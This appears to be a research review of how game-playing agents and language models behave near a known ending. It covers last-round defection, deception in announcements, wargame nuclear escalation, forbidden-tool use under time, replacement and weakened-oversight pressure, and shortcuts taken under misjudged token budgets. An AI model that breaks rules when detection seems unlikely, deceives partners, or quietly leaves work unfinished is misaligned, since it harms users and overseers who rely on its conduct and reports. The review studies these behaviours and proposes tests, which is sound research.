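Players may also choose a rule for the whole game instead of making a fresh decision in each round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who cooperate until someone defects, and who follow this rule with the same probability in every round. A player who very occasionally breaks the rule is about equally likely to do so in any of the $H$ rounds, so on average $(H-1)/2$ rounds of punishment follow. If $T$ is the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $P$ for mutual defection, breaking the rule doesn't pay as long as

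$$(H-1)(R-P) \ge 2(T-R)$$

With the payoffs above, that is true of any game with at least three rounds. The theory predicts cooperation even in the last round, when most people don't cooperate. But it could describe an AI agent that has learned to cooperate in general and does so without considering how much time is left.

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people cooperate only because they haven't yet worked out the best strategy, in which case practice should eventually stop them. In it, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays, a much longer period than usual. The typical round of the first defection moved earlier for several days, as expected if people were learning to reason backwards from the last round, but stopped moving after about a week.

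Mao and colleagues classed about 40% of the players as resilient cooperators, who avoided unravelling even when this significantly reduced their own payoffs. Their learning model predicted that a large enough minority of such players could permanently stop unravelling among a rational majority. The simplified calculation is consistent with this, since a 40% chance of a cooperative partner makes it worthwhile to cooperate until just before the last round.

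In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict each other's choices and found the predictions generally accurate. Players expected behaviour to develop differently in fixed-length games than in open-ended ones.

These findings may not apply to a group of AI agents that all run on the same model. Such a group might lack the mix of players that stabilised cooperation among people, so nearly all of its agents might defect early, or almost none. The change over the first week also suggests that a model could play a game differently the first time than after training on it many times.

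### A rise in the last block

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) simulated simple learning agents that tried to eavesdrop on a protected communication channel, and measured how their eavesdropping changed as an episode neared its end. Each episode had up to ten blocks of 100 decisions, and at each decision the agent could eavesdrop or hold back. A check followed every block, and the episode ended early if the check detected the agent. The agents could observe the block number, so they could tell how close the episode was to its end.

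Bagunu trained agents with three standard algorithms, and the agents became more active in the last block with all three. Activity rose to 1.3 times its earlier mean with Q-learning, 2.1 times with SARSA and 2.5 times with Double Q-learning. Bagunu then varied the length of the episodes at random between 5 and 15 blocks, so the agents knew how many blocks had passed but not how many remained. Activity then declined over the episode instead of rising at the end. Overall detection rates changed little.

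The comparison is good evidence that the rise depended on the fixed length. Bagunu explains the rise by arguing that detection in the last block brings no future penalty, because the episode is about to end. The same reasoning applies in the supplier example, but it fits the details of this experiment poorly.

Q-learning and Double Q-learning used a discount factor of 0.5 per decision, so a reward ten decisions ahead had about a thousandth of its full weight, and one a whole block ahead had practically none. These agents can hardly have held back in the early blocks to protect later rewards, so having no later rewards left to protect can't explain why they became more active at the end. The explanation fits SARSA better, because its discount factor was 0.99 and a reward 100 decisions ahead kept 37% of its weight, but the largest rise came from Double Q-learning.

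The rewards are also a problem. An agent lost 50 points if it was detected in any block, including the last, and earned 2 points for passing a check. Even without discounting, being detected in the ninth block was therefore only 2 points worse than being detected in the tenth. Bagunu also set the rewards so that acting earned nothing on average. An agent that optimised them perfectly would never have acted, so the activity must have come from imperfect learning or random exploration.

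Lack of practice could also explain the rise. Detection ended many episodes before the last block, so the agents had fewer chances to learn what to do there. The algorithms with higher detection rates also showed larger rises. But agents with random episode lengths should have had even less practice in the latest blocks, and their activity fell.

The activity figures also cover only episodes in which the agent was never detected. These were a minority for Double Q-learning, so its typical episode may have looked different. Retraining each algorithm with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99 would test Bagunu's explanation directly. If it is right, only agents that give weight to later blocks should show the rise. For now, Pardo and colleagues' trap shows the incentive more clearly, because its later penalties did fall outside the episode.

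### Language models and a known last round

Bagunu's agents trained for thousands of episodes, whereas a language model often learns about an ending only from its instructions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether models use this information. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one helped the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the human comparison data, while the average contributions of the Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) rose slightly.

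The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an indefinite horizon, with a stated chance of continuing after each round, than when it had a known length. But it did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified that round as the last. Teo treated the only exception, at one setting of the model's randomness, as noise. Teo concluded that the model associated open-ended games with cooperation but ignored how many rounds were left. All the models came from one family and were small by 2026 standards.

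To compare unknown and known endings, Pal and colleagues told five larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B) that a prisoner's dilemma would last either "at least" or "exactly" ten rounds. When told "at least", every model cooperated in every round. When told "exactly", GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier, while the other four models still cooperated throughout.

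Pal and colleagues concluded that none of the models used backward induction. GPT-5's choices are weak evidence for this, because the other models cooperated to the end. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting only in the last round earns 32 points instead of 30, and defecting sooner risks retaliation. GPT-5 may have waited until the last round to defect because it predicted that its partners would keep cooperating, not because it couldn't reason back to earlier rounds.

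The other four models may have understood the ending but had no strong aim to score points. The study's basic prompt said a player's reward was its total points but didn't tell the model to maximise them. When Pal and colleagues added that instruction in a separate test with no stated ending, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost all the time. A model's cooperation in a known last round may therefore depend on how the user describes its goal.

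In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found a sharper change in some newer models. Affonso tested 25 models in ten-round cooperation games, including several prisoner's dilemmas, and told them the number of rounds in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating completely in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, and GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

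Claude's 57% is hard to interpret. Claude cooperated almost every time in round 1, and much of its later decline could be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end. The leading models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defected, and Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated but less than 5% after its partner had defected. To isolate the effect of the ending, Affonso would need to report how often Claude defected in round 10 against partners that had cooperated in round 9.

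Retaliation doesn't easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation suddenly fell to zero, because the fall came in exactly the round that the prompt had identified as the last. The evidence is limited, since the leading models played only one game in each combination of game and opponent, and there was no comparison with an unknown ending. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of rounds overall, and a tester who looked only at that average, or who didn't tell the model when the game would end, would miss the change.

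### When the ending is uncertain

If a game ends at random, backward induction has no last round to start from, but the future can still be too short to make cooperation worthwhile. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models the probability $w$ that a prisoner's dilemma would end after each round, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting against a partner who never forgives gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. On average $(1-w)/w$ more rounds follow, so continued cooperation is worthwhile only if $w$ is at most 50%. The table shows how often two models cooperated.

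| Chance of ending after each round | Average number of later rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 3 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed when too few further rounds were expected, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more. These were older, small models, and the researchers ran each condition only once, as a tournament in which successful players multiplied. GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions in the 75% tournament before it was eliminated.

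Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked the models to explain their moves and had two other language models classify about 3,200 of the explanations. When the chance of ending was 25%, Gemini models cooperated on 63% of the moves whose explanations mentioned the horizon and 82% of the others. When the chance was 10%, mentioning the horizon made little difference. This suggests that Gemini used the information, although an explanation written alongside a move doesn't prove what caused the move.

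OpenAI's models cooperated slightly more when they mentioned the horizon. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated because this might build trust for later rounds. A model can therefore mention that a game will probably end without acting sensibly on that information.

Pal and colleagues varied the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50% and found similar differences between models. Claude and Llama didn't change their strategies. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini cooperated less at the start and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection.

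Models may not know which round of an experiment is the last, even when the number of rounds is fixed. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated about 90% of the time through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's first version compared this with backward induction, which predicts defection in every round. According to a later correction, the comparison didn't apply because the prompts never mentioned the game's length.

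### Defecting without lying

A player who defects in the last round without having promised anything has not lied, so an experiment that measures lying has to record what agents say they will do as well as what they do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each agent for a private plan, a public announcement and then an action. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, and played six games in groups of five, for ten rounds each.

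Agents can stop lying while remaining just as selfish, as one game shows. Five diners split a bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. Ordering the expensive dish is selfish because the others pay most of its cost. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, the agents chose the expensive dish throughout. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements falsely promised the cheap dish. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive one.

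Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements, which left everyone better off than keeping them would have. A high rate of false announcements therefore doesn't prove cheating, and an experiment on cheating would also need to record who gained from each false announcement.

Shi and colleagues reported the rate of broken announcements for each round. They tested 18 combinations of game and model in groups where every agent used the same model. Between the ninth and tenth rounds, the rate rose in four of these combinations, by at most 4 percentage points, and fell in twelve. This doesn't show that models remain honest at the end, because the prompts never said how many rounds there would be.

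The results are still a useful baseline for an experiment with a known last round. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round but only 8% in the tenth. Telling Claude that the tenth round was the last might bring back some of the false announcements if it had become more honest to protect its partners' trust, but should make little difference if it had simply learned to describe its choices accurately.

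A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), studied promises in games with only one round. Every choice in such a game is a last choice, so the results can't show whether models behave differently in earlier rounds. Most of the models broke promises without any sign in their written reasoning that they recognised they were doing so. Such broken promises wouldn't depend on a calculation about future penalties, so they might be equally common at the start and end of a longer game.

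No one seems to have measured lying by language models in a repeated game when the models know which round is last. An experiment could repeat Shi and colleagues' games with a stated length and compare the results with theirs. It should also include partners that still believe what the agent tells them in the last round. Lying gains nothing against a partner who expects to be cheated and ignores what the agent says, but someone who has relied on an AI agent's reports all day may well believe the last one too.

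## Language models facing a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran an experiment similar to the missing one on last-round lying. Language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. On each turn, a model declared what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Some games had a short deadline.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without first seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number that the models couldn't see: 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for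 threatening the opponent's cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory. A side won immediately if its lead was large enough. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

In twelve of the games, the models knew that play would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns at the latest. In the other nine, which Payne calls "open-ended", they knew that play would stop after 40 turns, so the comparison is between a near end and a distant one.

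| | Average action level, 40-turn limit | Average action level, short deadline | Wins, 40-turn limit | Wins, short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more than the other models. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a short deadline, but in only 17% of the longer ones. Its win rate, excluding games against a copy of itself, rose from 0% to 75%.

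Claude's median peak stayed at about 850, so the effect differs between models. Claude and Gemini had less room to escalate because they were already aggressive in the longer games. With a short deadline, GPT-5.2's average level rose only to match theirs.

The sample is small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in games with a short deadline. If the deadline made no difference, all six would fall in short-deadline games about 3% of the time. Tougher opposition in the longer games may explain part of the change, since GPT-5.2 met Claude, the strongest player overall, in three of its four longer games but only three of its eight shorter ones. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 lost all three longer games against Claude and won all three shorter ones.

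### What else changed with the deadline

Payne did not vary deadlines independently of scenarios. The longer games were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one, and the shorter games used four other scenarios. As Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadline therefore can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

The content of the scenarios matters because three of the four raised the stakes. In a contest for mineral deposits, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything. In another, a defeated government would fall and its leaders would be imprisoned or executed. In the third, Payne told both sides that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that escalated there may simply have been following the briefing.

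The fourth scenario, a military standoff with a 12-turn limit, had neither a winner-takes-all rule nor a threat to national survival. GPT-5.2 still peaked between 850 and 950, compared with 450 to 725 in the contest for minerals. Extreme stakes therefore don't seem to be the whole explanation. But the standoff briefing also encouraged nuclear escalation. It described a decisive conventional victory as difficult and told one side to rely on nuclear deterrence.

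The most useful test of the deadline's effect would compare the same scenario with and without one. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the imminent-attack scenario in which the deadline was not enforced, but gives no figures for those rounds, and the list of nine longer games doesn't include that scenario.

### The last turns

If the approaching end caused the escalation, most of it should come late. Payne doesn't report levels by the number of turns left, but six of the twelve short games ended more than two turns before their deadline. GPT-5.2 probably also escalated before the last turn it played. The short games lasted 11 turns on average, and ten turns at level 78 followed by one at 900 would give an average of about 150, but GPT-5.2's was 200. The earlier escalation could equally be a response to the deadline or to the scenario.

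The clearest reaction to an ending came in the contest for minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on turn 15, the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It also considered the risk of retaliation and judged certain defeat to be worse. Claude had no turn left in which to retaliate, so an agent maximizing only its score would have ignored that risk. GPT-5.2 seems to have given some weight to what would happen after the game, but to have overridden it because it was about to lose. This resembles gambling under a threshold reward more than indifference to later harm.

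In one game of the standoff, Claude had a large lead on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war without choosing it. To imitate accidents, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. This happened to GPT-5.2 after it chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other. The warning came on turn 5 of 15. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, on turn 4 of 15. Both the warning and Gemini's choice came in the scenario with the supposed imminent attack, and too early to count as last-turn behaviour.

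The tactical strikes came on turn 19 of 20, in a game against Gemini. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had signalled 350 but acted at only 80. On turn 19, it signalled 725 and chose 725, but the accident raised the result to 1,000. Gemini was surprised because it had learned to expect less than GPT-5.2 declared.

On turn 40, the last turn of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (level 175) but then threatened GPT-5.2's cities (level 850) and won. There were no later turns in which a loss of credibility could hurt it. However, across all turns of all games, 60% of Claude's actions above level 500 went beyond its signal, so this gap was not unusual for Claude.

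The false signal may not have been able to deceive anyone either. According to Payne's most explicit account of the rules, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, although another passage describes signals as communication within a turn. If the first account is right, a false signal on the last turn gained nothing. A test of last-turn deception would have to let the opponent see each signal before acting.

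### Deadlines in messages

Payne's deadlines were rules of the game. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) put deadlines in messages instead, so they could compare time pressure with other kinds of pressure on the same tasks. They gave 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden one, told them either would complete the task, and warned them of the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool then always returned an error, and the model learned that the error wasn't its fault.

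A model that didn't use the forbidden tool at first received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, all of one kind. It failed the test if it used the tool at any point. Across the 12 models, the average failure rate was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end of the messages. The table gives the final rate for each kind of pressure.

| Subject of the messages | Average of 12 models | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
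|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 46.4% | 15.9% | 44.4% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% | 17.3% | 49.4% |
| Financial losses | 49.0% | 10.8% | 52.6% |
| More power for the agent | 42.8% | 7.2% | 40.9% |
| Restriction or replacement of the agent | 45.3% | 9.7% | 35.7% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% | 11.8% | 55.2% |

On average, time pressure had about the same effect as other kinds of pressure. Claude reacted most to time and scarce resources, but GPT-4o did not. The messages about resources described a shortage, such as having one tool call left, so they don't show how the models would react to a surplus.

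The messages about oversight are relevant to whether models cheat when no penalty can follow. The strongest ones give the chance of being caught as 0.01%. GPT-4o failed more often under these messages than under any other kind of pressure, as we would expect if the risk of being caught had been deterring it. But OpenAI's o3 failed least often under them, in 8.5% of cases, compared with 12.6% under time pressure.

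The time messages also varied in ways other than the deadline. As the deadline came closer, they described worse consequences of delay, greater urgency and closer monitoring, and they offered the agent more resources. The senders also became more senior, from automated systems to executives and board members. A failure under time pressure could be a response to any of these changes.

The timing of the failures is evidence that the deadline itself did not have a large effect. Over half came before the first message or at the mildest level of pressure, which for time meant a deadline more than six months away. Sehwag and colleagues pooled all six kinds of pressure in this breakdown, so time could be an exception. If it isn't, most models that broke the rule did so long before the deadline was close.

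Some of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may not come from pressure. Each message also began another round in which the safe tool didn't work. If a model had a constant 3.5% chance of committing a violation in each of the 12 extra rounds, the total would rise by the same amount. The messages probably had some effect, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after one. But Sehwag and colleagues didn't test neutral messages, and a plain reminder to finish the task might have had the same effect.

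The forbidden tool's name affected the failure rate more than the kind of pressure did. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, the average failure rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the model still received the same warning about it. The most and least effective kinds of pressure differed by only about six percentage points.

### Tasks that no one could finish within the rules

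In PropensityBench, the safe route should have worked but kept failing. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) included tasks with no permitted solution, so the right response was to refuse and explain why. Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine, and compared low pressure with high pressure.

Jiang and Tang's main measure is the share of rule checks that an agent passes, averaged over the steps of a task. Under high pressure, this share fell from 71.1% to 54.5% for GPT-4o, from 69.2% to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 43.1% to 39.7% for Llama 3 70B. These figures don't give the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule, since one task can involve many checks. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, because they counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it.

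High pressure combined several things, so these totals don't isolate the effect of a deadline. One pair of examples comes closer. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane, and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It booked a flight as an exception when the user stressed the urgency, but refused without the urgent wording. The deadline, the rule and the lack of a solution were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the wording or, since this is a single pair, from chance.

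The medical examples are less informative. Under low pressure, an agent refused to prescribe antibiotics for a child with a fever. Under high pressure, an agent overrode a hardware lock to save an isolated patient whose condition was deteriorating. The second agent faced a different decision, with a life at stake, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

Jiang and Tang also tried hiding the pressure from the agent. One call to the model summarised the task without emotional language or details of tool failures, and a second call planned from the summary. With this filtering, Gemini's rule-keeping fell by 12.5 percentage points under high pressure, compared with 22.4 without it. GPT-4o's fell by 14.6 points, compared with 16.6. Jiang and Tang conclude that violations come from perceived pressure and not from the difficulty of the task. That may be partly true of Gemini, but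 most of GPT-4o's decline remained after the filtering and may have come from the conflict between the goal and the rules, which the summary would have preserved.

An agent that breaks more rules late in a long episode may be losing track of them, whether or not the end is near. In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps without corrective feedback, and agents followed fewer of the rules even though nobody had added urgency or a deadline. Testers can check for this by comparing agents at the same step in episodes of different lengths.

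### A formula for pressure

A later paper has the same results table but adds a theory. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, define the pressure on an agent as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{W}{r}\,m\right)$$

where $W$ is the work still required, $r$ the resources left and $m$ a multiplier for urgent language. The function $\sigma$ represents how sensitive a particular model is. In their theory, an agent weighs this pressure, multiplied by its estimated chance of failing, against a fixed penalty for breaking a rule. If following the rules means certain failure and breaking them means certain success, the agent breaks them once the pressure exceeds the penalty.

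Jiang and colleagues infer that pressure must grow without limit as resources run out, even in an easy task. This holds only if the remaining work doesn't also shrink. An agent with 10 steps of work and 20 steps left has a ratio of 0.5, and so does an agent with one step of work and two steps left. If the second agent finishes early, the remaining work $W$ is zero on the last step and so is the ratio, however much money the agent has left.

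The formula therefore describes only a shortage. It doesn't explain why an agent would use up a surplus, or why an ending would matter when the agent has enough time. Jiang and colleagues present it as a conceptual description, not something to calculate, and their experiments don't vary $W$ and $r$ separately. A direct test would move the deadline closer while keeping the ratio the same, so that any change in behaviour would be an effect of the ending itself.

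### Models about to be replaced

A model also loses its influence when its operator replaces it. In PropensityBench, messages about restriction or replacement started with rumours and escalated to a replacement risk of 85% to 99%. The average failure rate under these messages was 45.3%, slightly lower than under time pressure, and GPT-4o failed less often under them than under any other kind of pressure. At least in these scenarios, the prospect of replacement didn't make models unusually likely to break rules.

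These messages combined replacement with lost functions, tighter oversight and less secure resources. The forbidden tool completed the assigned task but didn't necessarily help prevent the replacement. A model might behave differently if breaking a rule could keep it from being replaced.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) also examined models facing replacement, in scenarios with threats and conflicting goals. Jiang and Tang cite it as evidence that capable models can knowingly break safety rules that conflict with their main objective, but they object that such studies often use fictional settings without realistic stakes.

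Even a clear result from such a test could be evidence of the opposite of an end-of-horizon distortion. A model that breaks rules to avoid replacement is trying to keep its influence, so it must value something that happens later. A model with an end-of-horizon distortion would give no weight to what happens after it is replaced, so it might skip the notes its successor needs or use up a shared budget, even though neither would delay its replacement.

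A tester could look for that by telling a model that another model with the same goals will take over at midnight whatever happens, and giving it work whose benefits arrive the next day. The tester would then compare how the model does the same work when no replacement is planned. Because the successor shares the model's goals and nothing can stop the handover, self-protection and conflicting goals would be much less likely to explain any difference.

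### Separating the ending from losing

Of these experiments, only Payne's shows behaviour that visibly depended on a last turn, and the best example involves a player that was losing. Both players face the same ending, but only the trailing player is running out of time to catch up. If the ending alone caused escalation, the leading player should escalate too. Payne could check this with the existing records by comparing leading and trailing players with the same number of turns left.

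PropensityBench shows that models break rules more often after repeated failures and pressing messages, but time plays no special role. Jiang and Tang's Tokyo example suggests that urgent wording can matter even when the deadline stays the same. The clearest evidence that an ending alone can change a language model's behaviour still comes from Pal and colleagues' games, where GPT-5 defected in the last round and only the stated length changed.

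None of these experiments gave a model a surplus that was about to expire, and none used a model released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.2's restraint in long games was a poor predictor of its behaviour in short ones, so a newer model that behaves well with plenty of time left still needs testing close to a deadline.

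## Language models running low on tokens, steps or tool calls

An AI agent's run can end because it uses up its tokens, steps or tool calls. A model's *context window* is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can use at once, including the text it is writing. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to working memory. The window fills up as an agent works, because instructions, tool results and replies normally stay in it. In late 2025, the standard window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 held 200,000 tokens.

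Developers also set their own limits. A step limit caps how many times the model can choose an action and see the result. A tool-call limit, or quota, covers only requests to a particular tool or service, such as an email search. A model that has used up a quota usually still has enough tokens to tell the user what it couldn't do, so the quota alone doesn't explain a false report.

### How a model learns what is left

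Without a token count, a model has to estimate how much of its context window remains. Sonnet 4.5 gets its total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, for example that it has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens. Anthropic trained it to use this information to keep working until the end.

A newer feature lets a developer set a token budget for a whole task. Several 2026 models support it, including Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5.5 does too. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model sees a countdown covering its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. In the guide's example, a model with 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 over its first three turns, which leaves 81,000. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to avoid stopping in the middle of an action. A separate hard limit cuts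 off any single response that grows too long.

The countdown can be wrong. Agent software often resends the whole conversation with each request. If the software also lowers the remaining budget itself, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes early, although it has plenty of tokens left.

Developers pay for the tokens a model generates, so they save money when it leaves some of its allowance unused. If training rewards only the quality of the answer, the model gains nothing from those savings under its objective, just as the purchasing agent gained nothing from keeping its last $300. The model would then have a reason to keep checking and rewriting its answer for tiny improvements.

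### Do models use up what is left?

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 rounds of simulated computer work in which other agents supply conflicting information. For example, one agent might report that a software release succeeded while the monitoring screen shows it failing. The models knew they had 20 steps per round. The reference solutions took 7 to 18 steps, with an average of about 10, so a competent model should usually have had steps to spare.

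Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step cap in 0.5% of rounds, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it in 89.2%. Opus 5 clearly didn't use steps just because it had them. But it passed only about a quarter of the rounds, so in almost three quarters it stopped with steps left and something wrong or unfinished. This is the opposite of a year-end rush to spend a budget, because some of the unused steps would have been worth using.

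Even the leading models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, such as releasing a lock on a shared file or handing a task to another agent. The models more likely overlooked these actions than skipped them out of indifference to what happens after the round. Other agents suffer the consequences, but the actions also counted towards the model's own score, so a model that cared only about its score would have performed them.

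Gemini 3.5 Flash's result doesn't prove that it spent steps needlessly. A model that needs 25 steps to finish would reach a 20-step cap, and so would a model that pads its work or repeats the same failed action. Lai and colleagues could help distinguish these cases by raising the cap to 40 on the same rounds. A model that needs 25 steps would stop at about 25, while one that uses every step it's allowed would continue to 40.

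On the benchmark, Opus 5 used 16% more tokens at its high effort setting than at medium, with no visible improvement: it passed 25.2% of the rounds at high and 25.3% at medium. However, the researchers chose the setting, so this doesn't show how the model treats an allowance that is about to expire.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, studied how coding sessions end when agents have no stated budget and no clock. The agents wrote programs to play games such as StarCraft II and decided for themselves when to stop. The researchers recorded how 1,110 sessions ended, across 19 games.

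If an agent had seen its program solve the game, it usually polished the program further and then stopped. Otherwise, session length depended mostly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically stopped after about 102,000 tokens of new input and GPT-5.6 Sol after about 1.3 million. A model's median stopping point varied little between games, although individual sessions varied two- to threefold. Most sessions ended before the context was full enough for the software to summarise it, so a shortage of context doesn't explain most of these stops.

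An experiment with an announced limit has to account for how long the model usually runs. If a model typically stops after 300,000 tokens, a session that ends just short of a 320,000-token limit might have ended there anyway.

Much of the late work in these sessions achieved little. In the roguelike, a dungeon game that every model played, the leading models' programs reached 90% of their final performance within the first 25% to 40% of a session. For seven of nine models, the last test typically re-ran an unchanged program, mostly on set-ups the agent had already tried. These agents had no stated budget to use up, but in a session with a budget, the same behavior might look like an attempt to spend what was left.

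Late testing can still be worthwhile. When Huang and Xiao gave Claude Fable 5 new set-ups for its tests, its finished programs' success rate on the hidden games was 12.4 percentage points higher on average, across the nine of twelve pairs of sessions that ran to completion. Two other models showed no clear gain. Whether an agent wastes its remaining budget therefore depends on how it uses that budget, which can't be determined from a count of tokens or tests.

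Huang and Xiao also cite a study in which GPT-5.4 agents used less than their allotted time while building a program to play Connect Four. Along with Opus 5's unused steps, this suggests that capable models often stop too early rather than use up their budgets needlessly. But neither *CLASHarness* nor *Compiled Agency* varied whether unused budget expired, so they can't show how expiry affects a model that has finished its task with a large allowance left.

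### A false shortage in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested Sonnet 4.5 and found that it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the limit of its context window. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when its estimates showed little space left, even if plenty remained. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety". Cognition said the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and gave these wrong estimates as very precise figures.

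Suppose the model has 60,000 tokens left and needs 25,000 to finish a program and 20,000 to test it. It can do both, but if it wrongly estimates that it has only 30,000 left, skipping the tests is a sensible decision given that estimate.

To fix this, Cognition turned on a mode with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000. After using 150,000 tokens, the model would appear to have 850,000 left instead of 50,000, so even a large underestimate would give it no reason to hurry. Cognition said this restored the model's normal behaviour.

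The usable space was the same with and without the fix, which is good evidence that the shortcuts came from the model's belief about its remaining space and not from the amount of text it had already processed. The evidence would be stronger with failure rates, which Nolan's account doesn't include, and the longer window may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. The fix also means that the developer has to make sure the work is saved in time, because a model that expects to have 800,000 more tokens won't prepare for a stop at 200,000.

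Despite the shortcuts, Sonnet 4.5 raised Devin's scores on complete tasks by 12%, Marcu (2025) reported in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*. A model can therefore score higher on average while behaving worse near a limit.

A model can also perceive a false shortage because it overestimates the remaining work. *Lost in Context*, a study of context anxiety, found that reasoning models sometimes give up on problems they can solve, partly because they misjudge how many tokens a solution needs. Jiang and colleagues' formula for pressure divides the remaining work by the remaining resources, so overestimating the work has the same effect as underestimating the resources. Cognition's fix could help with either error because it makes the apparent resources so large. *Lost in Context* also found that models can learn to use other strategies on long problems instead of giving up.

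When the shortage is real, doing less can be the right response. Anthropic warns that a model given a 20,000-token budget for a coding task that takes several hours may refuse to start, attempt much less or stop early with a partial result. All three are reasonable if the model tells the user, but they become a problem when the user believes the work is complete.

### Handovers and later models

An engineering article from Anthropic compares two ways for agent software to continue work beyond one context window. In *compaction*, the software summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent carries on. In a *context reset*, a new agent starts with an empty window and a written handover from the old one. With compaction alone, Sonnet 4.5 could still wrap up its work too early. Resets solved this problem, but they took extra time and tokens, and the new agent depended on the handover.

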